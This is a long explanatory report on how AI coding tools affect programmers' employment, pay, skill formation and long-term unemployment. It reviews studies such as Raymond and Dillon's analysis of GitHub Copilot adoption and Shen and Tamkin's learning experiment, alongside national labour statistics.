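If the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates, or employers want fewer of them for some reason other than AI, the smaller estimates that adjust for education are closer to the effect of AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge people acquire in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. This distinction matters for programmers because most of them have degrees. In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment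 fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources differed mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where about half of software developers work, the gap was similar in both, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. The survey therefore casts more doubt on claims about young workers in general than on claims about young developers, although its estimate for these industries has a wide margin of error, from 7 to 35 points.

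Young workers in exposed jobs may also have been more likely to work for firms that cut hiring because they were in trouble. To test this, the researchers compared occupations within the same firm. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, this method showed a fall of about 11 percent for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With the improved and extended data, it shows a fall of about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimated fall grew from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

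Remote work may also explain the decline in junior hiring, since it is harder to train a beginner whom colleagues rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for the lower share of juniors among new hires in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll data, but found that the link with AI exposure remained and the link with remote work shrank. The disagreement probably comes from the different data sources, and neither side has resolved it.

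According to the dashboard, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and other factors probably caused the earlier declines. Crane and Soto found that total coder employment fell behind mainly from mid-2024.

### Job postings, hires and headcounts

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that economic conditions, not AI, explain the weak market for beginners. In its data, postings for junior and senior jobs fell in parallel from spring 2022, when interest rates were rising and ChatGPT did not yet exist. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior postings should have fallen faster. Raymond and Dillon's data support the timing, since technical hiring at the companies they studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before GitHub Copilot went on sale to large companies.

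This finding can be true even though young workers' employment fell much more than older workers'. Postings count advertised jobs, hires count people who start work, and headcount includes everyone employed at a given moment. Equal falls in postings or hires can produce very unequal falls in headcount.

Suppose an industry has 100 programmers aged 22 to 25 and 200 older ones. In a normal year, 15 of the younger group leave the industry and 25 turn 26, so firms must hire 40 to keep the group at 100. The older group loses 40 people but gains the 25 who turned 26, so firms need to hire only 15 to keep it at 200. Then interest rates rise, and firms cut hiring by 20 percent at both levels, to 32 younger programmers and 12 older ones. After a year, the younger group has shrunk by 8 percent and the older group by 1.5 percent, even though AI had no effect on hiring.

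Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general hiring slowdown could hurt young people in exposed jobs most, since many of them first enter the labour market after college. But they found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. Accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also left the 18-point gap almost unchanged, though this check is limited because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap continued to widen after rates peaked and began to fall.

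The number of postings can also differ from the number of hires. A company may use one advertisement to fill ten graduate positions, or leave an advertisement online with no intention of hiring. "Junior" can refer to the experience an advertisement asks for, the level of a job title, or, in the payroll data, a worker's age. Grouping workers by age places a 24-year-old in a senior role among the young workers and leaves out a 40-year-old who has retrained as a programmer.

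Government hiring records are inconclusive. Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, found that early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says some of the decline may have begun earlier.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) compared firms instead of occupations. It used the résumés of 65 million workers to track junior and senior employment at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. It identified firms that had adopted generative AI by searching job postings for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build the technology into a firm's work.

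Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, while senior employment changed little. In the 2025 version of the paper, junior employment at adopting firms had fallen about 10 percent relative to senior employment after six quarters, compared with the same difference at other firms. The decline was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI, and employers increasingly removed tasks that AI can do from junior job postings.

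Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm rules out causes that affect both equally, such as a fall in sales. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons for adopting it may also lead them to hire fewer juniors. For example, to save money, a firm that had hired too many juniors in 2021 might both cut junior hiring and look for an AI specialist. The result is therefore better evidence than a comparison of occupations, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

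Raymond and Dillon show that simple comparisons of this kind can misleadingly suggest either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on whether they measure hiring or headcount. The companies that eventually bought GitHub Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021, before they could buy it. Compared with companies that never bought it, their technical hiring appears to fall by 10 percent after November 2022, but their technical headcount appears to rise by 7 percent because they kept the people they had hired during the boom.

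### GitHub Copilot and the dates of contract reviews

Ideally, researchers would decide by lottery which companies could use AI coding tools, and Raymond and Dillon found something close to that. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code on GitHub, which together employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38 percent of US programmers. In January 2023, GitHub, which is owned by Dillon's employer, Microsoft, began selling these companies a business version of Copilot.

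At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a tool like Copilot before developers can install it, and bringing them together takes time. They already meet when the company's GitHub contract comes up for its scheduled review, so it is much easier to consider Copilot then. Raymond and Dillon used the review dates on file in December 2022, a month before Copilot's business version went on sale, so a company's interest in Copilot could not have affected its date.

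Suppose one company had its review in March 2023 and another in March 2024. In between, both faced the same interest rates and slump in technology hiring, but only the first had a convenient opportunity to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon measure the change in hiring at the first company and subtract the change at the second. They do this for companies with many review dates and combine the results, a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

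A year after a review, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6 percent lower. The hiring figure understates the effect of Copilot because it is an average across all reviewed companies, and only about one in five bought the tool because of the review. The rest would have made the same decision without it.

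To undo the dilution, Raymond and Dillon divide one effect by the other:

effect of adoption = effect of review on hiring / effect of review on adoption

The paper measures hiring in logarithms, in which a 7.6 percent fall is −0.079. Dividing this by 0.193 gives −0.41, or a fall of about 34 percent. The same calculation with quarterly data gives a fall of 29 percent, the paper's main estimate.

The calculation assumes that reviews affect hiring only by leading companies to buy Copilot. This would be false if, for example, companies set hiring budgets at the same time of year as they review contracts. But reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch did not reduce the hiring of accountants. Technical hiring also fell gradually, starting about five months after the review, whereas a new budget would probably have cut it at once. GitHub's sales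 staff had given larger customers earlier review dates, but adjusting for company size and industry hardly changed the results.

These checks make a causal reading credible, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The 7.6 percent fall after a review is narrowly statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of adoption runs from a 61 percent fall in quarterly hiring to a 9 percent rise. The evidence that easier access to Copilot reduced hiring is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 29 percent figure.

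### Which hires disappeared

Raymond and Dillon classify interns, trainees and early-career staff as junior and everyone above them as experienced. Before Copilot, junior software engineers had finished their bachelor's degrees 4.8 years earlier on average, and experienced ones 8.7 years earlier. The estimated effects of adoption differ greatly between groups:

| Group | Change in quarterly hiring |
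|---|---|
| All technical staff | 29% lower |
| Junior software engineers | 40% lower |
| Experienced software engineers | 15% lower, could be chance |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | 24% higher, could be chance |

To test whether the amount of coding in a job mattered, Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate it from descriptions of positions that began before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47 percent of the described duties of software engineers, 15 percent for cybersecurity engineers and 7 percent for systems engineers. Junior hiring fell only in roles with a lot of coding. Among experienced staff, the amount of coding made no clear difference. This contrast is statistically much stronger than the estimate for technical hiring as a whole.

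Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the roles with the most coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot reduces this share to 52 percent.

Separations did not measurably increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent in the year after a review. Headcount hardly changed either. The average company in the sample had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring comes to 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff. A change that small would barely show in a company's annual report.

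Companies also advertised 14 percent fewer technical jobs after a review. Their vacancies did not stay open longer, as they would have if the companies had wanted as many people as before but struggled to find candidates with AI skills.

Companies continued to hire experienced software engineers in similar numbers but became more selective. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, newly hired experienced engineers had held their bachelor's degrees about 1.3 years longer, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hiring for these roles fell by about 13 percent, while internal appointments held steady. The qualifications of newly hired juniors did not change, so juniors who got jobs apparently did not have better degrees than those who missed out.

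Junior hiring fell even though experiments have found that AI tools speed up beginners the most. Companies may instead have given beginners' work to senior engineers. A beginner's job often consists of small coding tasks that a senior engineer has already defined, and with Copilot, the senior engineer may finish such a task in less time than it takes to explain it. An experienced engineer's job is harder to replace because it also involves designing systems and answering for the results. Companies may also have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to improve. Raymond and Dillon cannot separate the effect of such expectations from that of productivity gains that had already occurred.

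The study found no sign that companies moved hiring to India, where more than half of the sampled companies employed technical staff. Copilot could have made Indian engineers more attractive by helping them understand unfamiliar programs, or less attractive by doing the routine coding that companies often send abroad. The estimates for India are too imprecise to reveal even a fairly large shift in either direction.

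### What happens outside the large companies

The economy may have lost fewer or more junior programming jobs than the fall in hiring at companies that adopt AI suggests. The loss would be smaller if some people whom multinationals do not hire find similar jobs at smaller companies or start in cybersecurity instead. It could be larger if companies with Copilot produce software more cheaply and take customers from companies without it, which may then cut hiring too. Raymond and Dillon's method would miss part of these additional losses because it compares companies that have Copilot with companies that do not.

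Even at the companies in the sample, Copilot explains only part of the hiring slump. Their technical hiring fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 hires per company per quarter. This matches the main estimate for Copilot only by coincidence, since about half of the companies had not adopted the tool by then. Copilot accounts for 19 percent of the decline if it affected only the companies that bought it because of a review, and 51 percent if it affected all adopters equally. The rest, about half of the decline or more, came from other causes, such as interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom, unless the other adopters reacted more strongly than the ones Raymond and Dillon could measure.

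Raymond and Dillon's results also differ from those of Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where early-career employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard studied general chatbots in 11 occupations, while Raymond and Dillon studied a specialised coding tool and found a decline only in junior jobs with a lot of coding. An average across many occupations could easily hide such a decline.

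Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents that carry out whole tasks could replace more junior work and some of experienced engineers' work. Smaller and younger companies might respond differently, for instance by launching more products and hiring more people as coding gets cheaper. Large companies that train too few beginners now could run short of experienced engineers later and have to start hiring juniors again.

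## How AI tools change what programming skill is worth

Companies that bought GitHub Copilot cut their hiring of juniors more than their hiring of experienced engineers. A likely reason is that AI coding tools change the value of particular tasks, and juniors spend more of their time on the tasks the tools do best. Advertised pay has risen faster in occupations with high AI exposure than in other occupations, but much of the difference comes from a shift towards senior jobs.

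### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. A programmer's day might include writing code, designing systems, reviewing colleagues' work and finding out what customers want. If a programmer spends a share s of the day on a task, and the market value of that task falls by a fraction d, the value of the day's work falls by a fraction s × d. This assumes that every hour was initially worth the same.

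If AI tools reduce the market value of writing code by 60 percent, a junior engineer who spends 60 percent of the day coding loses 36 percent of the value of her current work (0.6 × 0.6), while a senior engineer who spends 25 percent of the day coding loses 15 percent (0.25 × 0.6).

Both engineers can reduce their losses by changing tasks. If the junior moves half of her coding time to work that has kept its value, her loss falls to 18 percent. But she may not yet know how to design a system, and her employer may not need another person to do it.

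A programmer can also use the tools to write more code. At 40 percent of the old price, she has to produce 2.5 times as much per hour to earn what she did before. Whether anyone buys the extra code depends on the price elasticity of demand, and so does the number of jobs.

The calculation gives the value of work, which can fall even if pay doesn't. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a company that finds a junior's work worth a third less may stop hiring juniors instead. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment changed more than pay.

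### Codified and tacit knowledge

Experienced programmers may be better protected from AI than beginners because a larger share of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but not fully explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

Tacit knowledge used to protect jobs from automation, because a programmer had to spell out every step before a computer could carry out a task. Language models learn from examples instead, so they can pick up skills that no one has put into words. The MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI may have overcome the limit Polanyi described.

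A skill may be safer from automation when a model has few examples to learn from than when the skill is hard to explain. Public code contains many repairs of common bugs, so a model can learn to make them even if the programmers could not say how they found the fault. But public code does not explain why a particular bank runs its payments program at three in the morning. An engineer who knows the reason has an advantage over the model, though that advantage could disappear if an AI agent gets access to old emails that explain it.

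### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

Automation can raise or lower the pay of the people who remain in an occupation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that the outcome depends on whether the machine takes over the easier or the harder part of the job. The argument assumes that people who cannot do an occupation's hardest task cannot enter it, and that each worker has to do all of the occupation's tasks that machines have not taken over.

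If software takes over the easier tasks in an occupation, workers spend more time on the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and competition among them lowers pay.

Two clerical occupations in the United States illustrate the difference. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with the harder work of tracing discrepancies. Computers also took over record-keeping and pricing from inventory clerks, who were left with counting goods and stocking shelves.

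| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated the expertise each task required by the words in its description, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of specialised knowledge. They report that pay rose by 18 percent when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between occupations.

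Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, however difficult those tasks were. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in the number of accounting clerks. Employers may have needed only so much bookkeeping, so they needed fewer clerks as productivity rose. Autor and Thompson exclude this possibility from their model by assuming a price elasticity of demand above 1.

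The theory predicts different outcomes for junior and senior programmers, because basic coding is one of a senior engineer's easier tasks and the hardest thing many juniors can do. Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers to concentrate on design and difficult problems and earn more. They expect entry-level pay to fall, but entry-level employment may rise as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

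So far, employment of young developers has fallen. The theory depends on automation leaving easier work for less skilled people to do, and that may not hold for junior developers. Inventory clerks still had shelves to stock after computers took over the pricing, but a senior engineer with an AI tool can take over a junior's whole assignment. Some of the predicted newcomers may also be missing from the figures, because official statistics still count a marketing manager who builds an app with an AI agent as a marketing manager.

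The prediction for senior engineers could also change as the tools improve. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems removed the skilled part of warehouse work and its robots are now removing the physical part, which may leave fewer and better-paid jobs. Programmers could go through these stages in reverse order. Tools that write routine code make design skills more valuable, but agents that can also design software would remove the expert tasks and open the work to more people.

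### What pay data show

In September 2026, several news reports described a widening pay gap between jobs with high and low AI exposure. Duprey reported in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (2026) that software pay in exposed roles had "surged 46%" since 2021. The figure comes from an analysis of US job postings that Jack Kennedy did for Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), a blog post from the interview-coaching company Four-Leaf, gives a fuller account.

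The 46 percent figure covers the most exposed third of all occupations, which includes marketing, banking and finance as well as software development, so it does not measure software pay alone. Advertised pay in the least exposed third, which includes nursing and cleaning, rose by 25 percent.

The mix of jobs behind these averages also changed. Between 2021 and 2026, entry-level jobs in the most exposed occupations fell from 29 to 10 percent of postings that listed a salary, while senior jobs rose from 22 to 47 percent. For example, if entry-level jobs paid $80,000, mid-level jobs $120,000 and senior jobs $170,000 in both years, this shift alone would raise average advertised pay from about $119,000 to about $140,000, or 17 percent.

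Kennedy therefore estimated how much faster pay rose in exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, each time holding something different constant:

| Held constant | Extra rise in advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% |
| Job title | 4.7% |
| Mix of senior and junior jobs within each occupation | 2.4%, could be chance |

The lowest estimate may be too low because it holds seniority constant. If AI is one reason employers now advertise fewer junior jobs, that control removes part of AI's effect. But even the highest estimate is far below the 21-point gap in the headlines.

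These results give little support to the prediction that AI raises senior pay and lowers junior pay. Duprey reports that since 2021, advertised pay for senior jobs has risen 45 percent in AI-exposed occupations and 28 percent in others, while the gap at entry level is only 2 points. But when Kennedy measured from 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the gap varied much less by seniority, and entry-level pay had risen about 5 points more in exposed occupations than in others. Most of the differences by seniority were not statistically significant.

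Advertised pay can also rise because employers raise their requirements. The large companies that adopted Copilot, for example, began hiring experienced engineers with more years since their degrees. Higher pay for these hires would not mean that the market pays more for the skills an existing engineer has. Job postings also show what employers offer before negotiation, and many omit salaries.

Hourly workers may be doing worse than salaried staff. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that between early 2025 and early 2026, advertised pay across the economy rose 2.9 percent for salaried jobs and 1.7 percent for hourly ones.

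*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using the Anthropic Economic Index to measure their exposure to AI. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while employment showed no measurable effect. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

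Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result. The economist Ben Zipperer raised another problem, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. If AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other staff and raise their pay. Exposed workers would then fall behind those staff without being worse off themselves. The study is also weak evidence about software developers, because it found no significant effect on top earners, and developers earn more than twice the national average.

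Some programmers may earn more by learning to work with AI. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren't budging* (2026) bases its figure on data from the recruitment firm Randstad and the labour-market analysts Lightcast. Employers often pay the premium as a bonus because their official salary ranges have not caught up. But such a premium may partly reflect the seniority of the jobs that call for AI skills. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reports that more than 60 percent of companies surveyed by the pay-data company Payscale had added AI skills to their job advertisements, but many did not pay extra for them.

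### What happened to Flash developers

A programming skill can lose most of its market without any fall in its hourly rate. In April 2010, Apple's chief executive Steve Jobs announced that the iPhone and iPad would not support Flash. In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) used records from a large online freelance market to follow the developers who specialised in Flash.

Freelance markets are a good place to look for falling pay. An employee's salary may stay the same for years after demand for her skills has dropped, but a freelancer negotiates a new price for each project. If Flash developers had been competing for too little work, their rates should have fallen quickly.

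Between 2010 and 2015, the number of Flash jobs on the platform fell by more than 80 percent, but average hourly pay did not fall. The number of applicants per job stayed about the same because developers left Flash about as fast as the jobs disappeared. Developers who stayed worked more hours on average.

Stable average pay could have hidden losses if the weaker developers had left. To check for this, Horton and Tambe matched Flash specialists with developers who had similar pay, experience and hours before Apple's announcement but worked in other technologies, and followed both groups. The Flash specialists were no more likely than the matched developers to leave the platform, and their average pay did not fall relative to that group's.

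Flash developers adjusted by applying for more jobs, including jobs less like their previous work. Many began to move while Flash work was still plentiful, and new developers avoided Flash altogether. Experience from one project helps a developer win the next, but Flash experience was unlikely to be of much use for long. In the published version, *The death of a technical skill* (2025), Horton and Tambe found that developers avoided declining technologies unless employers paid substantially more.

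Switching was still difficult, because learning Flash took months or years and experience in it did not make developers fully productive in other technologies. Older developers' pay and hours fell, while younger developers' pay rose slightly. A developer with five years left to work has less time to benefit from learning a new skill than one with thirty, so they have more reason to stay with the old one.

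By the definition of skill devaluation used here, Flash skills lost much of their value even though hourly rates held steady. Stable pay for programmers today is therefore weak evidence that their skills have kept their value, because pay could also hold steady if people leave the occupation, or stop entering it, quickly enough to prevent a surplus.

### Why programmers may have fewer ways out

Flash developers could protect their pay by learning other programming skills, which were in strong demand and already employed many people. If 100 Flash developers join 10,000 other web developers, they increase the supply by 1 percent and hardly affect pay. Learning another language does not protect programmers from AI coding tools in the same way, so they would have to move to a different kind of work. If a neighbouring field such as cybersecurity employed 5,000 people and 5,000 programmers tried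 to enter it, the number of people competing for its jobs would double.

New workers also respond more slowly. A freelancer could decide within weeks not to learn Flash, but a computer science degree usually takes four years. Students who enrolled before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 were still graduating in 2026, even if their view of the occupation had since changed.

Programmers are better off than Flash developers were in one respect. Customers stopped ordering Flash, but they still want software and may want more of it as it becomes cheaper. Programmers may therefore be able to move to other tasks within the occupation, such as design or review. This move is easier for people who already do some of that work.

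Programmers had to keep replacing their skills long before AI coding tools existed. A 2018 study by Deming and Noray, which Horton and Tambe discuss, found that the financial return to STEM degrees and jobs declines considerably over time because new technology makes old skills obsolete.

The speed of this decline greatly affects what a degree is worth. The hypothetical student's $200,000 degree from the earlier example raises her pay by $25,000 a year, a premium worth about $495,000 if it lasts forty years. If the premium instead shrinks by 7 percent a year, it halves in about ten years and is worth about $225,000, slightly more than the degree cost. If AI speeds up the decline to 15 percent a year, the premium halves in a little over four years and is worth about $132,000, so she loses about $68,000 on the degree.

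### How beginners learn with AI

AI coding tools may also affect the supply of experienced programmers. Juniors have traditionally become experts by fixing small bugs and writing simple functions, work that AI tools now do. If fewer people learn this way, existing experts may become scarcer and better paid, but beginners will find it harder to become experts.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who had used Python regularly for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They randomly assigned some of the developers to use an AI assistant and the others to work without one. After completing two coding tasks with Trio, everyone took a quiz on what they had learned.

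The group with AI scored 50 percent on average, and the group without it scored 67 percent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though some accounts, including one by The Decoder, describe it as 17 percent. It was equal to 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer in the AI group did worse than about 77 percent of those who worked without AI.

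The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest difference in scores was on questions about debugging, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. Debugging matters because people who let AI write code still need to notice when the code is wrong.

How developers used the assistant seems to have made a large difference. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, about as well as the group without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign these approaches at random, so the developers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or skilled to begin with.

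In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The experiment measured what developers remembered after one short session with one library, which may not predict what they will know after a year in a job. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period and found that newer groups of learners practise in a way consistent with using AI, but its tests cannot show that AI caused the change.

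Interviews suggest how the effect might work inside companies. In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to become engineers for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). They found that seniors now use AI to do much of the entry-level work they used to give juniors. Juniors miss out on the "productive struggle" of trying to solve a problem, failing and working out why. Students who want to practise without AI find it difficult when their classmates all use it.

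According to Yu and Moon, the seniors and juniors see the problem differently, so neither group can easily correct it. The seniors learned to program before these AI tools existed, while the juniors used them for part of their degrees. The interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, because Yu and Moon recruited the participants through their own contacts and the juniors had not yet started work.

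For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 employed interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. One engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." Bastos and Ribeiro identify a "formative paradox": employers increasingly want juniors who can judge AI's work, but relying on AI makes it harder to develop that judgment.

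The Brazilian engineer's rule would have kept her from using AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the library was new to everyone. But people do not always follow their own rules. The interviewees tended to deny that they themselves depended on AI, and a developer under deadline pressure may accept code she does not understand.

AI tools can also speed up learning. Autor and Thompson cite a study of customer service in which an AI assistant helped new agents reach mastery sooner. Similarly, a junior programmer can ask an AI tool to explain an unfamiliar program without waiting for a colleague. Consistent with this, developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations scored high, although they did no better than those who worked without AI.

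A company that trains a junior risks losing her to a competitor once she is experienced, so each company would rather hire people others have trained, but they can't all do so at once. Autor and Thompson expect other ways of gaining experience to develop if enough entry-level jobs disappear, and point to medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators as models. Some of these pay little or nothing, and others charge the learner, so beginners could bear more of the cost of becoming experts.

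Training beginners to become expert programmers is worth paying for only if experts remain useful. In chess, teams of people and computers could for a while beat either alone, until computers improved so much that human partners added nothing. If AI agents overtake software engineers in the same way, even a beginner who learns faster with AI could finish training after employers have stopped paying for the skill.

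## Long-term unemployment among programmers

Employers who need less of a skill tend to hire fewer people instead of cutting the pay of existing staff, so job seekers are hurt most. In the United States, a growing share of the unemployed have been looking for work for 27 weeks or more, the official threshold for long-term unemployment. The main statistics do not show how many of them are programmers. Related figures suggest that software workers are finding it harder to get a job than in 2022, though most are employed.

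### Low unemployment with long searches

Econofact's *Has long-term unemployment increased between May 2025 and 2026 in the US?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployed made up 17.8 percent of unemployed Americans in February 2023, 20.4 percent in May 2025 and 27.5 percent in May 2026. In November 2026 the share was about 28 percent, or 1.9 million people, while total unemployment was only 4.0 percent, according to official US data cited in *美国长期失业人口达190万人 占失业人口28%* (2026) from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. In the past, the share rose after recessions, but *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds that the recent rise is an exception.

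Low layoffs combined with low hiring can produce this pattern. Suppose 120 people in a town lose their jobs every month, and each unemployed person has a 12 percent chance of finding work each month. Six months after losing their jobs, 46 percent of each month's group are still searching (0.88^6). Unemployment settles at 1,000 people, because at that level 12 percent, or 120 people, find work each month, matching the number who lose their jobs.

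If monthly layoffs and the monthly chance of finding work both halve, to 60 people and 6 percent, unemployment stays at 1,000, but 69 percent of each group laid off is still searching after six months (0.94^6). Once the town has settled into this pattern, the long-term unemployed also make up 69 percent of all its unemployed, up from 46 percent. The real share is lower because most Americans find work faster than this.

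Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, told the trade publication CIO Dive in spring 2026 that the risk of losing a job had hardly risen, but "if you become unemployed, it is much harder to get a job now". Total employment was still barely changing in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

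The long-term share can also rise because people who recently lost their jobs find work. If a town has 800 recently unemployed people and 200 long-term unemployed, and 200 of the recently unemployed find work, the long-term share rises from 20 to 25 percent although nobody is worse off. The economist Berger (2026) argues in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that this happened over the past year. Unemployment fell almost entirely among people who had been searching for 14 weeks or less, and the number searching for longer did not change.

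Berger's explanation does not cover the whole period since 2023. The number of long-term unemployed grew from about 1.1 million that year to 1.9 million, according to an analysis cited in *Number of Americans unemployed for 6 months has surged ahead of midterms* (Blake, 2026). Most of the increase came by the end of summer 2025. Since then, the long-term unemployed have made up between 1.0 and 1.2 percent of the labour force.

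The share of unemployed people who have been out of work long-term has risen most among mid-career university graduates, a group that includes many programmers. The Minneapolis Fed found that this share rose from 22 percent in 2018 and 2019 to 29 percent in the most recent year. Graduates are still less likely than other workers to be long-term unemployed, but the gap is shrinking.

Workers often lose their unemployment benefits as soon as they pass six months without a job, because benefits last at most 26 weeks in most states (Bhagia, 2023, *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*).

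### Unemployment among software workers

In March 2026, 3.9 percent of US technology professionals were unemployed, up from 3.1 percent a year earlier, according to figures from the industry association CompTIA that CIO Dive reported. Their unemployment rate was still below the national rate of 4.3 percent, but the gap had narrowed. The figure covers technology occupations in general, so the rate for programmers alone could differ.

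Layoffs are low in the economy overall but higher in technology. In February 2026, employers in the information industry laid off 2.4 percent of their staff, more than double the average of 1.1 percent. This industry includes software publishers, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts former information workers who have been unemployed for 15 weeks or more. In YCharts' *US Unemployed Persons* (2026), which reproduces the series, the number fell from 72,000 in April 2025 to 60,000 in April 2026. It was 27,000 in April 2022. Single months are unreliable, since the series jumped from 43,000 in December 2025 to 68,000 in January 2026. Averaging the first four months of each year gives a steadier picture:

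| January to April | Information workers unemployed 15 weeks or more |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 25,750 |
| 2024 | 54,500 |
| 2025 | 74,500 |
| 2026 | 63,500 |

The number of long job searches in the industry nearly tripled in two years and then fell by about 15 percent. The fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that better AI coding tools are steadily increasing long-term unemployment. But it does not prove that more people found software jobs, because the count also drops when people stop looking or take jobs outside software.

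None of these series isolates programmers. Most software developers work outside the information industry, so most unemployed developers are missing from the table. The series also leaves out people looking for their first job.

Israel's labour ministry reports on developers separately. According to Calcalist's *Software developers face rising unemployment as Israel’s tech sector evolves*, the number of employed developers grew by more than 10 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, then levelled off at about 80,000. Their unemployment rate rose to 3.5 percent in 2025 after a decade of low rates, with no similar increase in other technology occupations. The number of people seeking high-tech jobs has doubled since 2022 to about 16,300, and just over half of them are software developers or systems analysts.

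Developer unemployment can rise without mass layoffs, because new graduates keep arriving after an occupation has stopped growing. The ministry attributes the 2023 and 2024 slowdown in high-tech employment to high interest rates, political instability and war, among other causes. These causes do not easily explain why developers did worse than other technology workers in 2025, when technology occupations as a whole grew by 4 percent. AI coding tools could explain it, but so could a shift in investment from ordinary software to AI and data projects. The figures do not show how long the job seekers had been looking for work.

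### Recent computer science graduates

The New York Fed, another regional bank of the US central bank, tracks graduates aged 22 to 27. In the first quarter of 2026, 5.7 percent of them were unemployed and 41.5 percent were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree. Hannah, the hypothetical graduate in the clothes shop, stopped counting as unemployed in the official figures when she took that job, but the New York Fed would count her as underemployed.

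The latest figures by subject are older. The New York Fed (2026) released them in February, and they describe 2024. The technology site Techstrong.it compares several subjects:

| Subject | Median early-career pay | Unemployed | Underemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | $58,000 | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 5.1% | 47.1% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 7.0% | 19.1% |
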